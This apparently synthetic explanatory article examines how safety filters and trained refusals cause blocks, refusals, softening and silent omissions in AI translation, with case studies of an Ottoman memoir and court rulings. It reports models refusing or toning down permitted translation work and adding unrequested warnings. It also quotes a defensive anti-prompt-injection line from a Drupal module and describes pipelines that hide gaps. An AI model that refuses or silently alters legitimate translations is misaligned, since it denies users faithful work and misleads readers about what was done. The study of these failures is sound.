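# Safety Filters and Censorship in Machine Translation

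## How AI translation works and where passages can go missing

Machine translation uses software to turn a text in one language, the source text, into a text in another, the target text. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, now do much of this work. The companies that run these models also run safety filters, which are classifiers separate from the model that score text for categories such as hatred, sex or violence and block text that scores too high. The companies also train the models themselves to decline some requests.

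Both measures are mainly meant to stop a model from producing harmful material for someone who asks for it. They suit translation poorly because someone else has already written the material. A survivor's account of a massacre, a war novel or a racist leaflet that a historian needs to read may contain the same words as a threat. If a filter blocks such a passage, or the model declines to translate it or makes it milder, the translation no longer matches the source. This breaches what human translators call fidelity, the duty to render the source without adding, cutting or altering anything. Most people who use a translation cannot read the original, so it is hard for them to notice the breach.

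### From rules to general language models

Early translation software applied dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand. Statistical systems came next, using large collections of existing translations to estimate which phrase in one language usually corresponds to which phrase in another. Neural networks then replaced them. *Experiments With Machine Translation*, a comparison by the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, describes opposite faults in the last two generations. Statistical systems translated short phrases with little reordering, so their output was clumsy but close to the source, while neural systems write fluently but translate more loosely. One major commercial system turned a Spanish sentence meaning "He didn't comment" into a long one about a man who made a point of telling everybody that he would never take a side in public. Even without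 a safety filter, then, a translation can stray far from the source, and fluent prose is poor evidence that it is accurate.

Neither generation refused to translate. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (Kocmi, Macháček and Bojar, 2021) describes the training data for neural translation as pairs of source texts and their translations. A network trained on such data therefore learns from examples of translating and none of refusing. The system attempted an insult or a description of torture like any other sentence, though the result might be bad. An operator who wanted to suppress something had to add a separate program, such as a forbidden-word filter.

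A general language model, by contrast, first learns from a vast body of mixed text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Translation is one of thousands of tasks it can be instructed to do, and its tendency to refuse carries over to that task.

Some products now offer both the older and newer kinds of translation system. Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026) announced a release that lets customers choose a neural system or a language model such as GPT-5.1 each time they send text. Google sells a neural model for speed and a "Translation LLM" based on Gemini, its family of language models, for quality. Google's *Translate text* lists the general Gemini models as a third option. MultiLingual's *Beyond the Marketing*, a trade-press review, reports that Google has also rebuilt its own translation engine around Gemini 3 Pro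 and that OpenAI has released a direct competitor to Google Translate.

The choice of translation engine can determine whether a safety filter applies. Microsoft's language-model translation option requires a resource on its Foundry platform, and Microsoft applies default safety settings to every model it hosts there except the speech recogniser Whisper.

### The pipeline, step by step

A user who uploads a document sees one operation, but a chain of programs called a translation pipeline splits the document into pieces, sends them to a translation system and joins the results.

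The first program cuts the source text into segments, usually sentences or paragraphs, partly because translation services limit the size of requests. A single request to Azure Translator can carry up to 1,000 texts for the neural system but only 50 for a language model, and each text for the language model can be only a tenth as long as the neural system allows. Researchers also split text. In experiments on social media posts, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, gave their models one line at a time. Splitting also affects filtering, because the classifier may receive a sentence such as "They shot the men by the well" without the heading that identifies the document as a memoir or a court exhibit.

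Next, the program puts an instruction in front of each segment, such as a request for an English translation and nothing else. It sends both to the provider's API, the interface through which other software uses the model. The provider's filter scores the instruction and the segment together.

This happens at the input filter, before the model has written anything. Microsoft runs each prompt through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Each classifier has four severity levels from safe to high, and the filter blocks the levels that the customer has selected. Microsoft rates personal experiences of violence as low and detailed descriptions of rape as high. It rates historical references to genocide and the Holocaust as medium, even where the writer neither endorses nor glorifies them. Terms related to violence can also count as safe in a generic historical context,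 so it is hard to predict how the filter will rate a given testimony. Still, under these definitions, a filter set to block medium and above will block some sober historical writing.

The language of the text adds more uncertainty. Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in other languages. That warning would apply to a refugee's statement in Tigrinya, for example.

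If the prompt passes, the model may translate the segment, or its training may lead it to return an apology instead, or a translation with the obscenity and cruelty softened. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filters act as a barrier and do not directly influence how the model behaves, and the model gets no feedback when they block something. Switching off the filters therefore does not remove the model's trained reluctance. When the filters are on, they can also remove a passage that the model translated faithfully.

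That removal happens at the output filter, which scores the target text before the provider releases it. This score is separate from the source text's because the words and language are different, so a passage might pass in Tigrinya and fail in English, which the classifier was trained on. When a program requests the whole answer at once, it usually gets all of it or none. When it requests a stream, which delivers words as the model writes them, Microsoft keeps sending text until the filter detects something, so half a paragraph may already have arrived.

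With each response, the provider includes a code giving the reason the response ended. The last program in the chain collects the responses and assembles the translations, in order, into a finished document. It can do this without checking the codes.

### What a program receives when a filter blocks

Every response from a web service carries a status number. The number 200 means success, and 400 means the service rejected the request. A response from a language model also carries a finish reason or stop reason, which normally shows that the model reached a natural end. Providers publish their codes for developers in pages such as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Google's *Safety settings* and OpenAI's *Chat*. The codes differ between companies, and at Google they also differ between services.

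| Provider | Signal when a filter blocks | Text returned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Status 200, stop reason `refusal`, usually with a policy category | None, or a fragment to discard |
| Google (Gemini API) | Status 400, with a code such as `safety` or `prohibited_content` | None |
| Google (Google Cloud) | A block reason for the prompt, or a finish reason such as `SAFETY` for the answer | None |
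| Microsoft (Azure) | Status 400 for a prompt; finish reason `content_filter` for an answer | None, or rarely a fragment |
| OpenAI | Finish reason `content_filter` | The answer without the omitted content |

Anthropic labels a response a refusal when a safety classifier blocks it, which can be confusing because the model itself may not have declined anything. When the model does decline, its answer arrives as ordinary text, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. A block arrives with a success status code, so monitoring that only counts errors will miss it. In batches, where a customer submits many requests at once, each blocked request also comes back as a succeeded result. A translation agency that runs 10,000 segments overnight could get 10,000 succeeded results without knowing how many are empty.

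OpenAI returns the model's own refusals in a field separate from the content, which makes them easy to catch. Without such a field, a program has to recognise a refusal by its wording. Nishimwe and colleagues used a script to do this with their output.

Some providers return scores along with the code. On Google Cloud, each category gets a probability and a severity, both between 0 and 1. In one sample response from Google, the filter blocks an answer as dangerous content with a probability of 0.95 and a severity of only 0.43, so a filter can assign a high probability to a category and still rate the text as moderate. OpenAI makes scores optional. When a developer requests them, the model still generates its answer as usual, and the developer decides what to do with it. OpenAI defines its violence category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, so any honest account of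 a war should score high. The company advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block. Since GPT-5, OpenAI may also hold back a streamed answer from a user who seems to be breaking its rules while it runs further checks, and if the answer fails them, no text appears. It currently restricts users for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

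Developers have varying control over this. In the Gemini API, the adjustable filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters, and each has four settings from "off" to "block most". According to Google, they have been off by default since Gemini 2.5. When switched on, they block text based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability score than "The robot slashed me up".

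Some Google protections, such as those for child safety, stay on regardless of the developer's settings, and they can block translations. In *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user translating a dataset into Filipino reports being blocked under both codes with every adjustable filter at its loosest setting. This single report doesn't show how often such blocks happen.

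Microsoft lets customers set the filter levels separately for prompts and answers, but only customers with its approval may switch the filters off or have them label text without blocking it. Anthropic lists its classifier refusals as always on, but customers can set a "fallback" option that sends a blocked request to another Claude model, which, according to Anthropic, can usually answer it. For some categories, the company recommends no other model, and the request stays blocked. The fallback option is sensible for a translation pipeline, though two models may then translate different parts of the same document. The response records which model answered, but a reader of the joined document could not tell.

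### Four kinds of loss

Suppose the source text contains a sentence that means "The guards beat him to death." It can go wrong in four ways.

- **Block:** a safety filter returns no translation for the segment. The pipeline gets an empty field or an error, with a code.
- **Refusal:** the model declines in words. The pipeline gets a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" where the translation should be.
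- **Softening:** a translation arrives, but it makes the source milder than it is, for example "He died after an incident with the guards."
- **Silent omission:** the sentence is missing from the target text and the reader has no sign that it is missing.

The first three describe what the provider returns, while a silent omission describes what the reader ends up with. It can result from a block, from a refusal if a clean-up script deletes the apology, or from a model leaving a sentence out of a longer passage and finishing normally. Softening is the hardest for a pipeline to catch, since the text is there and every code is normal.

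Nishimwe and colleagues distinguish between cutting text and toning it down, which are easily confused under the word "censorship". They compared the guidelines behind four collections of translated social media posts, in English, French and German, and identified five ways a translator can handle slang, misspellings, swearing and similar features. For two of the collections, they inferred some of the rules from the translations themselves. To *normalise* is to put text into standard form, such as by correcting a spelling mistake. To *copy* is to carry something over unchanged, such as an emoji. To *transfer* is to find an equivalent, so that the English LOL becomes the French MDR.

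The remaining two actions appear in none of the human guidelines. The researchers added them because they can be expected of machines. To *omit* is to skip something altogether. Their examples are as small as a username or a web address, but leaving out a whole sentence is also an omission. To *censor* is to replace offensive language with something less offensive, as when "fucked up" becomes "made a mistake". This includes figurative language. In another example, a fan's joke about not having killed himself after a boring game becomes a statement about not having harmed himself.

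The four projects' guidelines for human translators all call for open profanity to be translated with an equally profane expression in the target language. Three of them also require the translator to restore a swear word that the original writer partly masked with an asterisk. Some translation services offer to mask profanity, but the customer chooses that option. A machine that tones down a swear word without being instructed to therefore departs from all four sets of guidelines.

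### How a block becomes a silent omission

Every provider in the table signals a block in some way, and the pipeline has a record of which segment it sent and what came back. Whether the reader learns of the block depends on the code that other people wrote around the model.

Some programs make it obvious when a translation fails. A user named stijnstroobants reported that a module for Drupal, a widely used program for running websites, throws an error when Gemini blocks a prompt, because the module tries to read the first answer in a response that contains none. This is a bug, but users won't mistake the error for a translation. The sample program in Microsoft's announcement of the new Azure Translator handles failures better, catching any error and printing a line stating that the translation failed.

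Other code fails without raising an error, and it can look reasonable. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* tells developers to check the stop reason every time, and its main example handles a block as a separate case. A second example on the same page is a function that collects a long answer in several parts. It adds each response's text to the result, or an empty string if there is none, and the only stop reason it checks for is the length limit. If a developer copied this function into a translation pipeline, a blocked segment would come out as an empty string, and the passage would be missing from the translation with no error to show it.

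The signal can also disappear before it reaches the developer's code. Many companies reach models through gateway software, which sends requests to several providers and converts the answers to a common format. astralhpi's *fix(gemini): propagate safety filtering info for Vertex AI and Gemini responses*, a proposed correction to one such gateway, describes a conversion step that dropped Gemini's safety codes. Programs behind the gateway always got the finish reason "stop", which indicates a normal ending, when they should have got "content_filter", so even a developer who checked every code would not have noticed a problem.

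An invented example shows the whole sequence. A witness gives a statement in a language that the investigator cannot read. A faithful English translation would run:

1. The soldiers came to our street on a Tuesday morning.
2. They told the men to line up beside the well.
3. My brother had a fever, so I asked the officer to let him sit down.
4. The officer shot him in front of me.
5. Then they marched the rest of us to the school.
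6. We slept on the classroom floor for nine nights.
7. Each evening the guards called some of the women out to help in the kitchen.
8. They raped them there, my cousin among them.
9. On the tenth day a truck took us to the border.
10. I have not been back.

The pipeline splits the statement into ten sentences and sends each as a separate request. Eight translations come back, but the filter blocks sentences 4 and 8, and those responses contain a code and no text. The developer did not want one bad response to ruin a long job, so the pipeline takes a common precaution. If a request fails or returns nothing, it writes a line to the log and goes on to the next. The last program joins the eight translations with a space between sentences.

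The translation the investigator receives omits the killing and the rapes, which are presumably why anyone took the statement. Its eight sentences still read fluently. A man with a fever asks, through his sister or brother, to sit down, and the others go on to the school. The women help in the kitchen, and then a truck comes. Every sentence is complete, and every pronoun has a referent. The phrase "the rest of us" makes sense because the sick man presumably stayed behind to rest. The only record of the removal is two lines in a server log.

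Even with the filter behaving the same way, a different decision in the code would change the outcome. If the code stopped at the first failure, the investigator would get three sentences or an error message and would ask what had happened. If it put the untranslated original in the empty places, the investigator would see two sentences in a foreign script and could send for an interpreter.

Segment size also affects how easily missing text is noticed. If the pipeline had sent the statement as two five-sentence paragraphs, each would have contained one of the offending sentences. If the filter had then treated the paragraphs as it treated those sentences, the investigator would have received a blank page, which is very hard to overlook. Sentence-by-sentence translation loses less text, but the smaller gaps are easier to miss.

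Blocked sentences also add up. If a filter blocked one sentence in a hundred at random, a 300-sentence document would have only about a one in twenty chance of coming through complete (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). Real blocks cluster in violent or sexual passages instead, so many documents would lose nothing while a few would lose a great deal. *LLMs for Translation* (2025) studies a document of the heavily affected kind, an Ottoman prisoner's memoir run through Gemini.

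### A translation module that set off the filter

In the invented case the source text set off the filter, but the pipeline's own wording can also do this. In *Default prompt flagged with content violation*, jonas139 reported a fault in a Drupal module that translates web pages with a language model. As a safeguard, the module's developers had ended its default prompt with a sentence telling the model to discard any text after it that tried to trick the model, and to treat such text as a prompt injection, meaning a hidden command planted in the text. Prompt injection is a reasonable concern for a program that feeds other people's web pages to a model. But jonas139 was using GPT-4 and GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure, whose filter blocked the prompt.

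The error message did not identify the classifier responsible. Microsoft runs one for "user prompt attacks", which is designed to detect attempts to get around a model's rules, and a sentence about tricks and prompt injection may well resemble such an attempt. When jonas139 removed the sentence, the translation came through correctly, so the content of the web pages does not seem to have been the cause.

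The explanation was in Drupal's system log, the "watchdog". The entry listed Azure's content management policy as the reason and included a suggestion to change the prompt. Site visitors don't read that log, and administrators may not either. In this case, the faulty sentence went out with every request, so translation never worked, which gave someone a reason to open the log. If a single paragraph on a single page had been the trigger, the log would have held the same message, but nobody would have had much reason to look for it.

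## What Gemini left out of an Ottoman prisoner's memoir

In 2024 Merve Tekgürler, a historian at Stanford University, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro translate an eighteenth-century memoir one sentence at a time. The memoir's author, Osman Agha, was an Ottoman soldier who spent 11 years as a prisoner of war in Austria. According to *LLMs for Translation*, the paper on the test, Gemini blocked 174 of 755 Ottoman Turkish sentences, or 23%. The blocked sentences include his account of being put in shackles, an accusation of sexual assault and an eyewitness report of soldiers robbing and killing Muslims.

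### The prisoner and his book

Osman Agha (1670–1725) came from Temeşvar, now Timișoara in Romania. He finished his memoirs in 1724, and the British Library holds the manuscript. Very few people wrote autobiographies in Turkish at that time. His memoirs describe fighting, beatings, imprisonment and a relationship with a widowed Austrian noblewoman. Towards the end, he escapes in disguise and travels across Austria.

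He wrote in Ottoman Turkish, which used a form of the Arabic script and borrowed heavily from Arabic and Persian. Turkey adopted the Latin alphabet in 1928 and replaced much of the old vocabulary. Tekgürler explains in *Semantics of Empire* (2024), a conference abstract on the same project, that even native Turkish speakers now need training to understand such a text. Very few readers of an English version could check it against the original.

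Tekgürler's interest began with teaching. History programmes in North America work mainly in English, so whose history undergraduates read depends on which texts scholars translate. A language model might help by producing a rough draft for a scholar to correct.

Testing the filter on an old text avoided an ethical problem. Courts and aid agencies need translations of statements by modern victims of war, but an experiment on those statements would pass living people's stories to a commercial model. Osman Agha and his immediate relatives died long ago, and his book poses the same difficulties for a filter. It describes war and death, mentions sexual assault and uses old terms such as "infidel" that would be offensive if applied to people today, yet it does not call for violence or hatred.

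The book also had a technical advantage because its Ottoman text and English translation had not appeared side by side. One scholar published the Ottoman text in Latin letters, and another published the translation. Either text may have been in Gemini's training data, but Gemini is unlikely to have learned them as a matched pair that it could reproduce.

### An earlier test of three Ottoman texts

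Tekgürler first encountered the blocks in an earlier Stanford course project, *Semantics of Empire*, which was meant to train a translation system for Ottoman Turkish and compare it with general language models, not to study safety filters. For some sentences, Gemini returned four safety ratings and no translation. Tekgürler ran the three test texts through the model with its standard filters and again with the filters disabled.

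| Text | Sentences | Untranslated, filters on | Untranslated, filters off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, 1875 | 2,693 | 176 (6.5%) | 5 |
| Chronicle of a Russo-Ottoman war, 1781 | 424 | 41 (9.7%) | 1 |
| Osman Agha's memoirs, 1724 | 628 | 86 (13.7%) | 3 |

Gemini translated almost everything once the adjustable filters were off, so those filters caused nearly all of the losses. Even the novel lost about one sentence in fifteen. The prisoner's memoir lost twice as large a share, as one would expect if violence sets off the filter. But the language of the texts also gets further from modern Turkish further down the table, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from content and how much from language.

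The translation quality scores did not reflect these omissions. One such score, chrF, measures how closely strings of letters in the machine's output match a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the memoirs, Gemini scored 36.61 with its filters on, when one sentence in seven was missing, and 36.60 with them off, when the translation was nearly complete. The scores were almost identical because the calculation excluded empty translations.

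Gemini was also an attractive choice, since version 1.5 had the best chrF score on the memoirs of all the systems tested in the later conference abstract, at 38.09 against 37.71 for GPT-4.

### Two passes and a German control

For the main study, a program matched sentences in the Ottoman text with their counterparts in the English translation, producing 755 pairs. Tekgürler asked Gemini to translate the Ottoman half of each pair separately, following a sample notebook that Google publishes for developers. The first pass left 208 sentences untranslated. Tekgürler sent those again and counted only the 174 that failed both times as blocked.

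Gemini translated 34 of the 208 sentences, about one in six, on the second attempt. It may have worded the translations differently the second time and the filter scored them lower, or ordinary technical faults may have caused some of the first failures. A pipeline that tried each sentence only once would have lost 28% of them.

Tekgürler repeated the test with a German translation of the memoirs, published in 1954, to check whether the gaps arose because Ottoman Turkish is rare in the data that models learn from. Gemini blocked 327 of 1,699 German sentences, or 19%, and plots of the blocked sentences looked much alike in the two languages. Since Gemini handles German well, the rarity of Ottoman Turkish cannot be the main cause of the gaps.

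The remaining gap of four percentage points does not show that the filter treats Ottoman more strictly, because Osman Agha's sentences are longer than those in the German translation. The Ottoman text has 1,095 sentences and the German has 2,101. A longer sentence is more likely to contain something that sets off a filter, and that alone could produce a higher rate per sentence.

### Where the figure of 14% comes from

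The abstract of *LLMs for Translation* states that Gemini flagged between 14% and 23% of the manuscript. The 23% figure matches the result for the Ottoman text, but the 14% figure matches neither language, since the German result is 19%.

The 14% figure most likely comes from the course project, where 86 of 628 sentences from the memoirs (13.7%) went untranslated. That test used fewer sentences and an older model, and its quality scores reappear in the conference abstract, *Semantics of Empire*, labeled Gemini 1.0. *Semantics of Empire* gives a range of "14 to 20% in different passes", although its table lists 174 blocked sentences out of 755, or 23%. The 14% figure is therefore not a reliable low end for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

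The phrase "of the manuscript" is also slightly too broad, because the 755 pairs come from a text of 1,095 sentences, and the matching program merged or dropped the rest. Gemini might have blocked a larger or smaller share of the complete book.

### What the filter flagged

Google's adjustable filters sort text into four categories, and a sentence can fall into several at once. *Semantics of Empire* lists every combination. The totals below add up the combinations for each category, so the percentages sum to more than 100 because of the overlaps.

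| Category | Ottoman (174 blocked) | German (327 blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 130 (75%) | 184 (56%) |
| Sexually explicit | 50 (29%) | 138 (42%) |
| Hate speech | 58 (33%) | 74 (23%) |
| Dangerous content | 41 (24%) | 79 (24%) |

Harassment was the category the filter flagged most often in both languages, although it fits a memoir poorly. Google defines harassment as threatening, intimidating, bullying or abusive comments that target another individual. Osman Agha reports threats and abuse, much of it directed at himself, and everyone involved died centuries ago. Tekgürler attributes the flags to the filter's failure to distinguish between using abusive language against someone and mentioning it.

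The "dangerous content" category fits no better. Google defines it as text that promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities, which a prisoner's recollections of the 1600s seem unlikely to do. Hate speech hardly worked as a separate category, because whenever the filter flagged a sentence in the Ottoman text for hate speech, it also flagged it for harassment.

The mix of categories differs between the languages more than the overall rates do. Sexual content accounts for 29% of the Ottoman blocks and 42% of the German ones. This may be because the two sets of sentences cover different parts of the book, and the German set may include more of the love story. The filter may also react differently to the two languages, but the counts alone are not enough to tell whether either explanation is right.

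The sexual flags cluster in the part of the story where Osman Agha grows close to the noblewoman after her husband's death. Flags for harassment and hate speech appear throughout the book, as do captivity and war. Tekgürler takes this pattern as further evidence that the memoir's content triggers the blocks. Someone who read only the unblocked sentences would miss proportionately more of the relationship than of the rest of the memoir.

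### How the scores lead to a block

Google sorts the filter's probability and severity scores into four levels each, from negligible to high. For Gemini 1.5 Pro on Google Cloud, the standard method blocks a text if either score reaches the chosen level. A mildly offensive sentence can therefore be blocked because the classifier assigns a high probability that it is offensive. Google's *Understand and use safety settings*, a guide from the period, gives medium probability as the default blocking level.

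In the memoir, the probability and severity scores mostly rose together, with a correlation coefficient of 0.914 for the Ottoman text and 0.935 for the German (1 would be a perfect correlation). The severity score therefore gave the filter little additional information. If a classifier's confidence rises with the brutality of a scene, it will be highest for the gravest passages, which are often the ones a historian or a court needs most.

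### Three blocked sentences

In one sentence, a man beats Osman Agha for as long as he likes, then has him taken to a blacksmith's workshop to be shackled and from there to prison. This is the only blocked sentence in either language that the filter placed in all four categories. The beating explains some of those categories, but the filter also gave the sentence a medium severity of 0.637 for sexually explicit content, although nothing in the scene is sexual.

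Tekgürler traces this to a single word, *kerhâne*. In Ottoman Turkish it means a place of work, and after the word for blacksmith it means a forge. In modern Turkish it means only a brothel. When Tekgürler turned the filters off, Gemini used the context to translate the word correctly as "forge". A separate classifier had missed that context and blocked the translation.

This explanation depends on which text the classifier checked. Tekgürler writes that the filter blocked prompts, which would contain the Ottoman word. Google's current documentation lists the adjustable filters among its checks on the model's responses, and a classifier would have had no basis for associating a response that said "forge" with a brothel. The German results partly support Tekgürler's account, because the filter did not place any German sentence in all four categories. If the German version of this sentence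 was among the 1,699, it was flagged in fewer categories without the ambiguous word. A direct test would be to substitute another Ottoman word for a workshop and send the sentence again.

In the second example, the speaker accuses another man of taking a young woman's virginity and ruining her, and says she now fears she is pregnant. The filter flagged this as harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content, the last with a high severity of 0.867. Tekgürler objects that sexual assault is not sexually explicit content.

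Google's definition of the category partly justifies flagging the accusation. It covers "references to sexual acts or other lewd content", and the sentence does refer to a sexual act. The very high severity score is much harder to defend, because the sentence doesn't describe the act and is about the harm done to the woman. A better classifier would have let the blacksmith's workshop through, but even a perfectly accurate one could have flagged the accusation under such a broad definition. To prevent that, Google would have to change the category or stop applying it to translations.

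In the third example, Osman Agha watches Austrian soldiers plunder and murder Muslims. Their officers try to stop them, and some mounted officers shoot a few of their own men, but the other soldiers carry on. The filter rated the severity as low, at 0.282 for harassment and 0.357 for hate speech, but its confidence was above 60% in both cases, which was enough for a block.

Losing this sentence would distort the history, because the reader would miss both a victim's evidence of the killings and his evidence that some enemy officers used force against their own side to prevent them. Tekgürler is concerned that blocking such complicated accounts silences the people who suffered.

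### A block that no setting could remove

Gemini left one passage untranslated even with the adjustable filters off. The passage mentioned an age of fifteen in connection with sexual content. When Tekgürler changed only the age, making it an adult's, Gemini translated the passage, which strongly suggests that the age was the trigger.

Tekgürler then tried a plain statement in modern Turkish in which a fifteen-year-old girl reports that she was sexually assaulted. Gemini 1.5 did not translate that either, again with the filters off. The likely cause in both cases is Google's built-in child-safety protections, which cover prompts as well as responses, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*. But a strict rule on minors is easier to justify for the memoir passage than for a victim's own report.

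The second result may matter more to present-day users than anything else in the study, because a social worker or police officer who receives such a statement in an unfamiliar language urgently needs to understand it. But Tekgürler tested only one sentence on one model, which is enough to show that such a block can happen but not to estimate how often.

The finding may also account for the three sentences of the memoirs that remained untranslated in the course project, even with the filters disabled. Tekgürler could see no reason for these gaps at the time, but an unchangeable rule would explain them.

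### How far the result carries

The study tested a model that Google has since replaced. Google closed Gemini 1.5 Pro to new projects on April 29, 2025, and its developer pages now use Gemini 3.8 Flash in their examples. The adjustable filters, which did most of the blocking in the study, are now off by default. Google also ties each filter version to a model version and may change the filter for the next model. The 23% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a current Gemini model would leave out.

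A historian who sent the memoirs to a current model with default settings would probably get a translation of nearly all of the text, since only three of 628 sentences failed when Tekgürler turned the filters off. This does not help users of a product whose developer has turned the filters on, and the built-in protections apply even when the filters are off.

Some evidence suggests that newer versions of Gemini still block work on existing text. Lantern, an online collection of research findings, summarises *Dual Standards*, a 2026 study in which researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how heavily other models had moderated their answers. Gemini blocked every attempt, citing safety, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed the whole task. Judging moderation differs from translating, so the result doesn't show how much of a memoir would go missing, but both tasks involve processing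 troubling words that are already in the text.

Using a single book also limits the result. A prisoner's memoir contains far more violence than most documents people translate, so its rate of loss should not be applied to contracts, news or letters. The rate may be a fair guide for war testimony, but a modern statement would differ from the memoir in length, vocabulary and tone. The novel and the chronicle in the course project give a rough idea of how much the rate varies between texts, though for an older model.

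Sending each sentence separately also mattered, because the filter never saw the surrounding pages, where an old man is plainly telling his life story. Longer segments might have been blocked less often, but each block would have left a larger gap. Tekgürler expects gaps to become harder to notice as models accept longer texts, since readers can easily miss a few untranslated sentences in a long document. That is plausible, but the study did not test it by giving readers a translation with gaps.

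Tekgürler examined a handful of the blocked sentences closely and did not ask independent judges to rate all 174, so it is unknown how many Google's own rules would have allowed. This makes little difference to the translation's fidelity, because the sentences are missing whether or not the filter followed those rules.

Repeating the experiment on a current model would take little work. Copyright in the published translations prevents Tekgürler from releasing the full set of sentence pairs, but a researcher needs only the source sentences to count blocks. Running them both individually and in whole chapters, with the filters on and off, would also show how much the missing context contributed.

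## How often models refuse or soften, and which texts they affect

Gemini failed to translate 23% of an Ottoman prisoner's memoir, which is near the top of the range that researchers have measured. Language models usually leave well under 1% of general test sentences untranslated, but a filter blocked more than half of the attempts to translate one harmless news story. These rates differ mostly because researchers chose different texts and counted different things as failures.

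### General text

Some of the best figures for general text come from *MultiSlav* (Kot, Koszowski and colleagues, 2025), which compared new translation models for Slavic languages with commercial systems as they stood in March 2024. The researchers translated 997 sentences from Flores-101, a standard multilingual test set, in all 20 directions between Czech, English, Polish, Slovak and Slovene. Out of 19,940 translations, GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 (0.55%) and PaLM-2, Google's predecessor to Gemini, returned nothing for 23 (0.12%). The researchers checked every gap by hand and found that the sentences all touched on matters such as racial stereotypes, sex, manslaughter, drugs or explosives.

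These numbers may come from very few sentences. Each sentence was translated in 20 directions, so six sentences could account for all 109 of GPT-3.5's gaps. A test set with twice as many sentences about explosives might well have produced twice the rate of gaps.

"When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish, but the filter blocked the Czech translation. Kot and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction of translation affects the filter, though a single pair of results could be due to chance.

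Google Translate skipped nothing and scored 90.5 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 90.7 for PaLM-2 and 89.8 for GPT-3.5. Using it would therefore have avoided the gaps with almost no loss of quality.

The rates reported in 2026 are lower still. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned empty output for 4 of 21,599 test sentences (0.018%) because its filters blocked political content. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), researchers had a model turn 17,495 sentences of African American English into standard English. A safety filter blocked 10 of them (0.06%), mainly for violent insults or sexual content that mentioned minors.

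### Court rulings and texts that break the rules

Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court uses language models on its own computers to draft translations, and its criminal cases contain much worse material than Flores-101. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) searched more than 15,000 public rulings for long paragraphs containing a word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. They picked out 648, then kept the 100 most severe, 89% of which concerned sexual offences or minors. They asked five models to translate these extracts between German, French, Italian and English, and repeated each request three times.

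| Model | Refused to translate | Translated but added a warning or comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All five are open models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers ran them without a provider's filter, so the refusals came from the models' own training. Wuhrmann and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates for everyday court work, since the vast majority of the rulings contain nothing sensitive. Qwen3 handled the hardest 100 passages with no recorded refusals or comments, so such failures are avoidable.

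In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had the opposite concern, that models translate too willingly. They used an uncensored model to write 1,357 texts that broke OpenAI's rules and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. When the task was translation, 51% of the texts led to harmful output on average, as judged mainly by OpenAI's moderation classifier. The other 49% were not necessarily refusals, since some may be softened translations and others may be faithful ones that the classifier failed to flag. Still, the figure suggests that models lose or alter far more of a text that really breaks the rules than of ordinary prose.

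### One harmless story, eleven attempts

The highest rate comes from the smallest test, reported in GDELT Project's undated post *More Experiments With LLM Translation*. The filter blocked six of PaLM's 11 attempts (55%) to translate two paragraphs of a Chinese-language news story, while ChatGPT translated them in every run shown. In the story, a child in a hair salon cuts off a large piece of a customer's hair while the child's mother looks at a phone. The mother pays compensation, and people online complain about badly behaved children.

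PaLM's response gave no category or score for the blocks, only the value "blocked: true". But it listed 241 output tokens (word fragments) alongside an empty text field, so PaLM had apparently written a translation that the output filter then discarded. This would also explain why the same Chinese text passed five times. PaLM worded its translation differently on each run, calling the girl a "spoiled child", a "brat" or a "naughty child", so the filter was scoring a different English text each time.

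Eleven attempts are too few to estimate the blocking rate precisely, even for this passage. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 23% to 83%. Because the attempts all used one story, the result also doesn't show how often PaLM blocked news in general.

The test is more useful as evidence that blocks can be partly random. If each attempt had an independent 55% chance of failing, five attempts would leave the passage untranslated only about 5% of the time. Retrying worked much less well on the Ottoman memoir, where a second attempt translated only about one in six blocked sentences. Those sentences presumably scored well above the filter's limit, while the salon story scored close to it. Refusals can also be partly random. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27% of the variation in their models' behaviour to chance, since the same model sometimes refused a request and then accepted it.

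### Why the rates differ so much

| Date | Model | Text | Blocked, refused or empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | PaLM | One news passage, 11 attempts | 55% |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ottoman prisoner's memoir, 755 sentences | 23% |
| 2026 | Five open models | 100 severe extracts from court rulings | 0–7% |
| March 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 997 general sentences, 20 directions | 0.55% |
| March 2024 | PaLM-2 | The same sentences | 0.12% |
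| 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21,599 test sentences, languages of north-eastern India | 0.018% |

The type of text probably affects the rates most. People translating news or manuals will see rates like those at the bottom of the table, while those translating testimony may see rates nearer the top.

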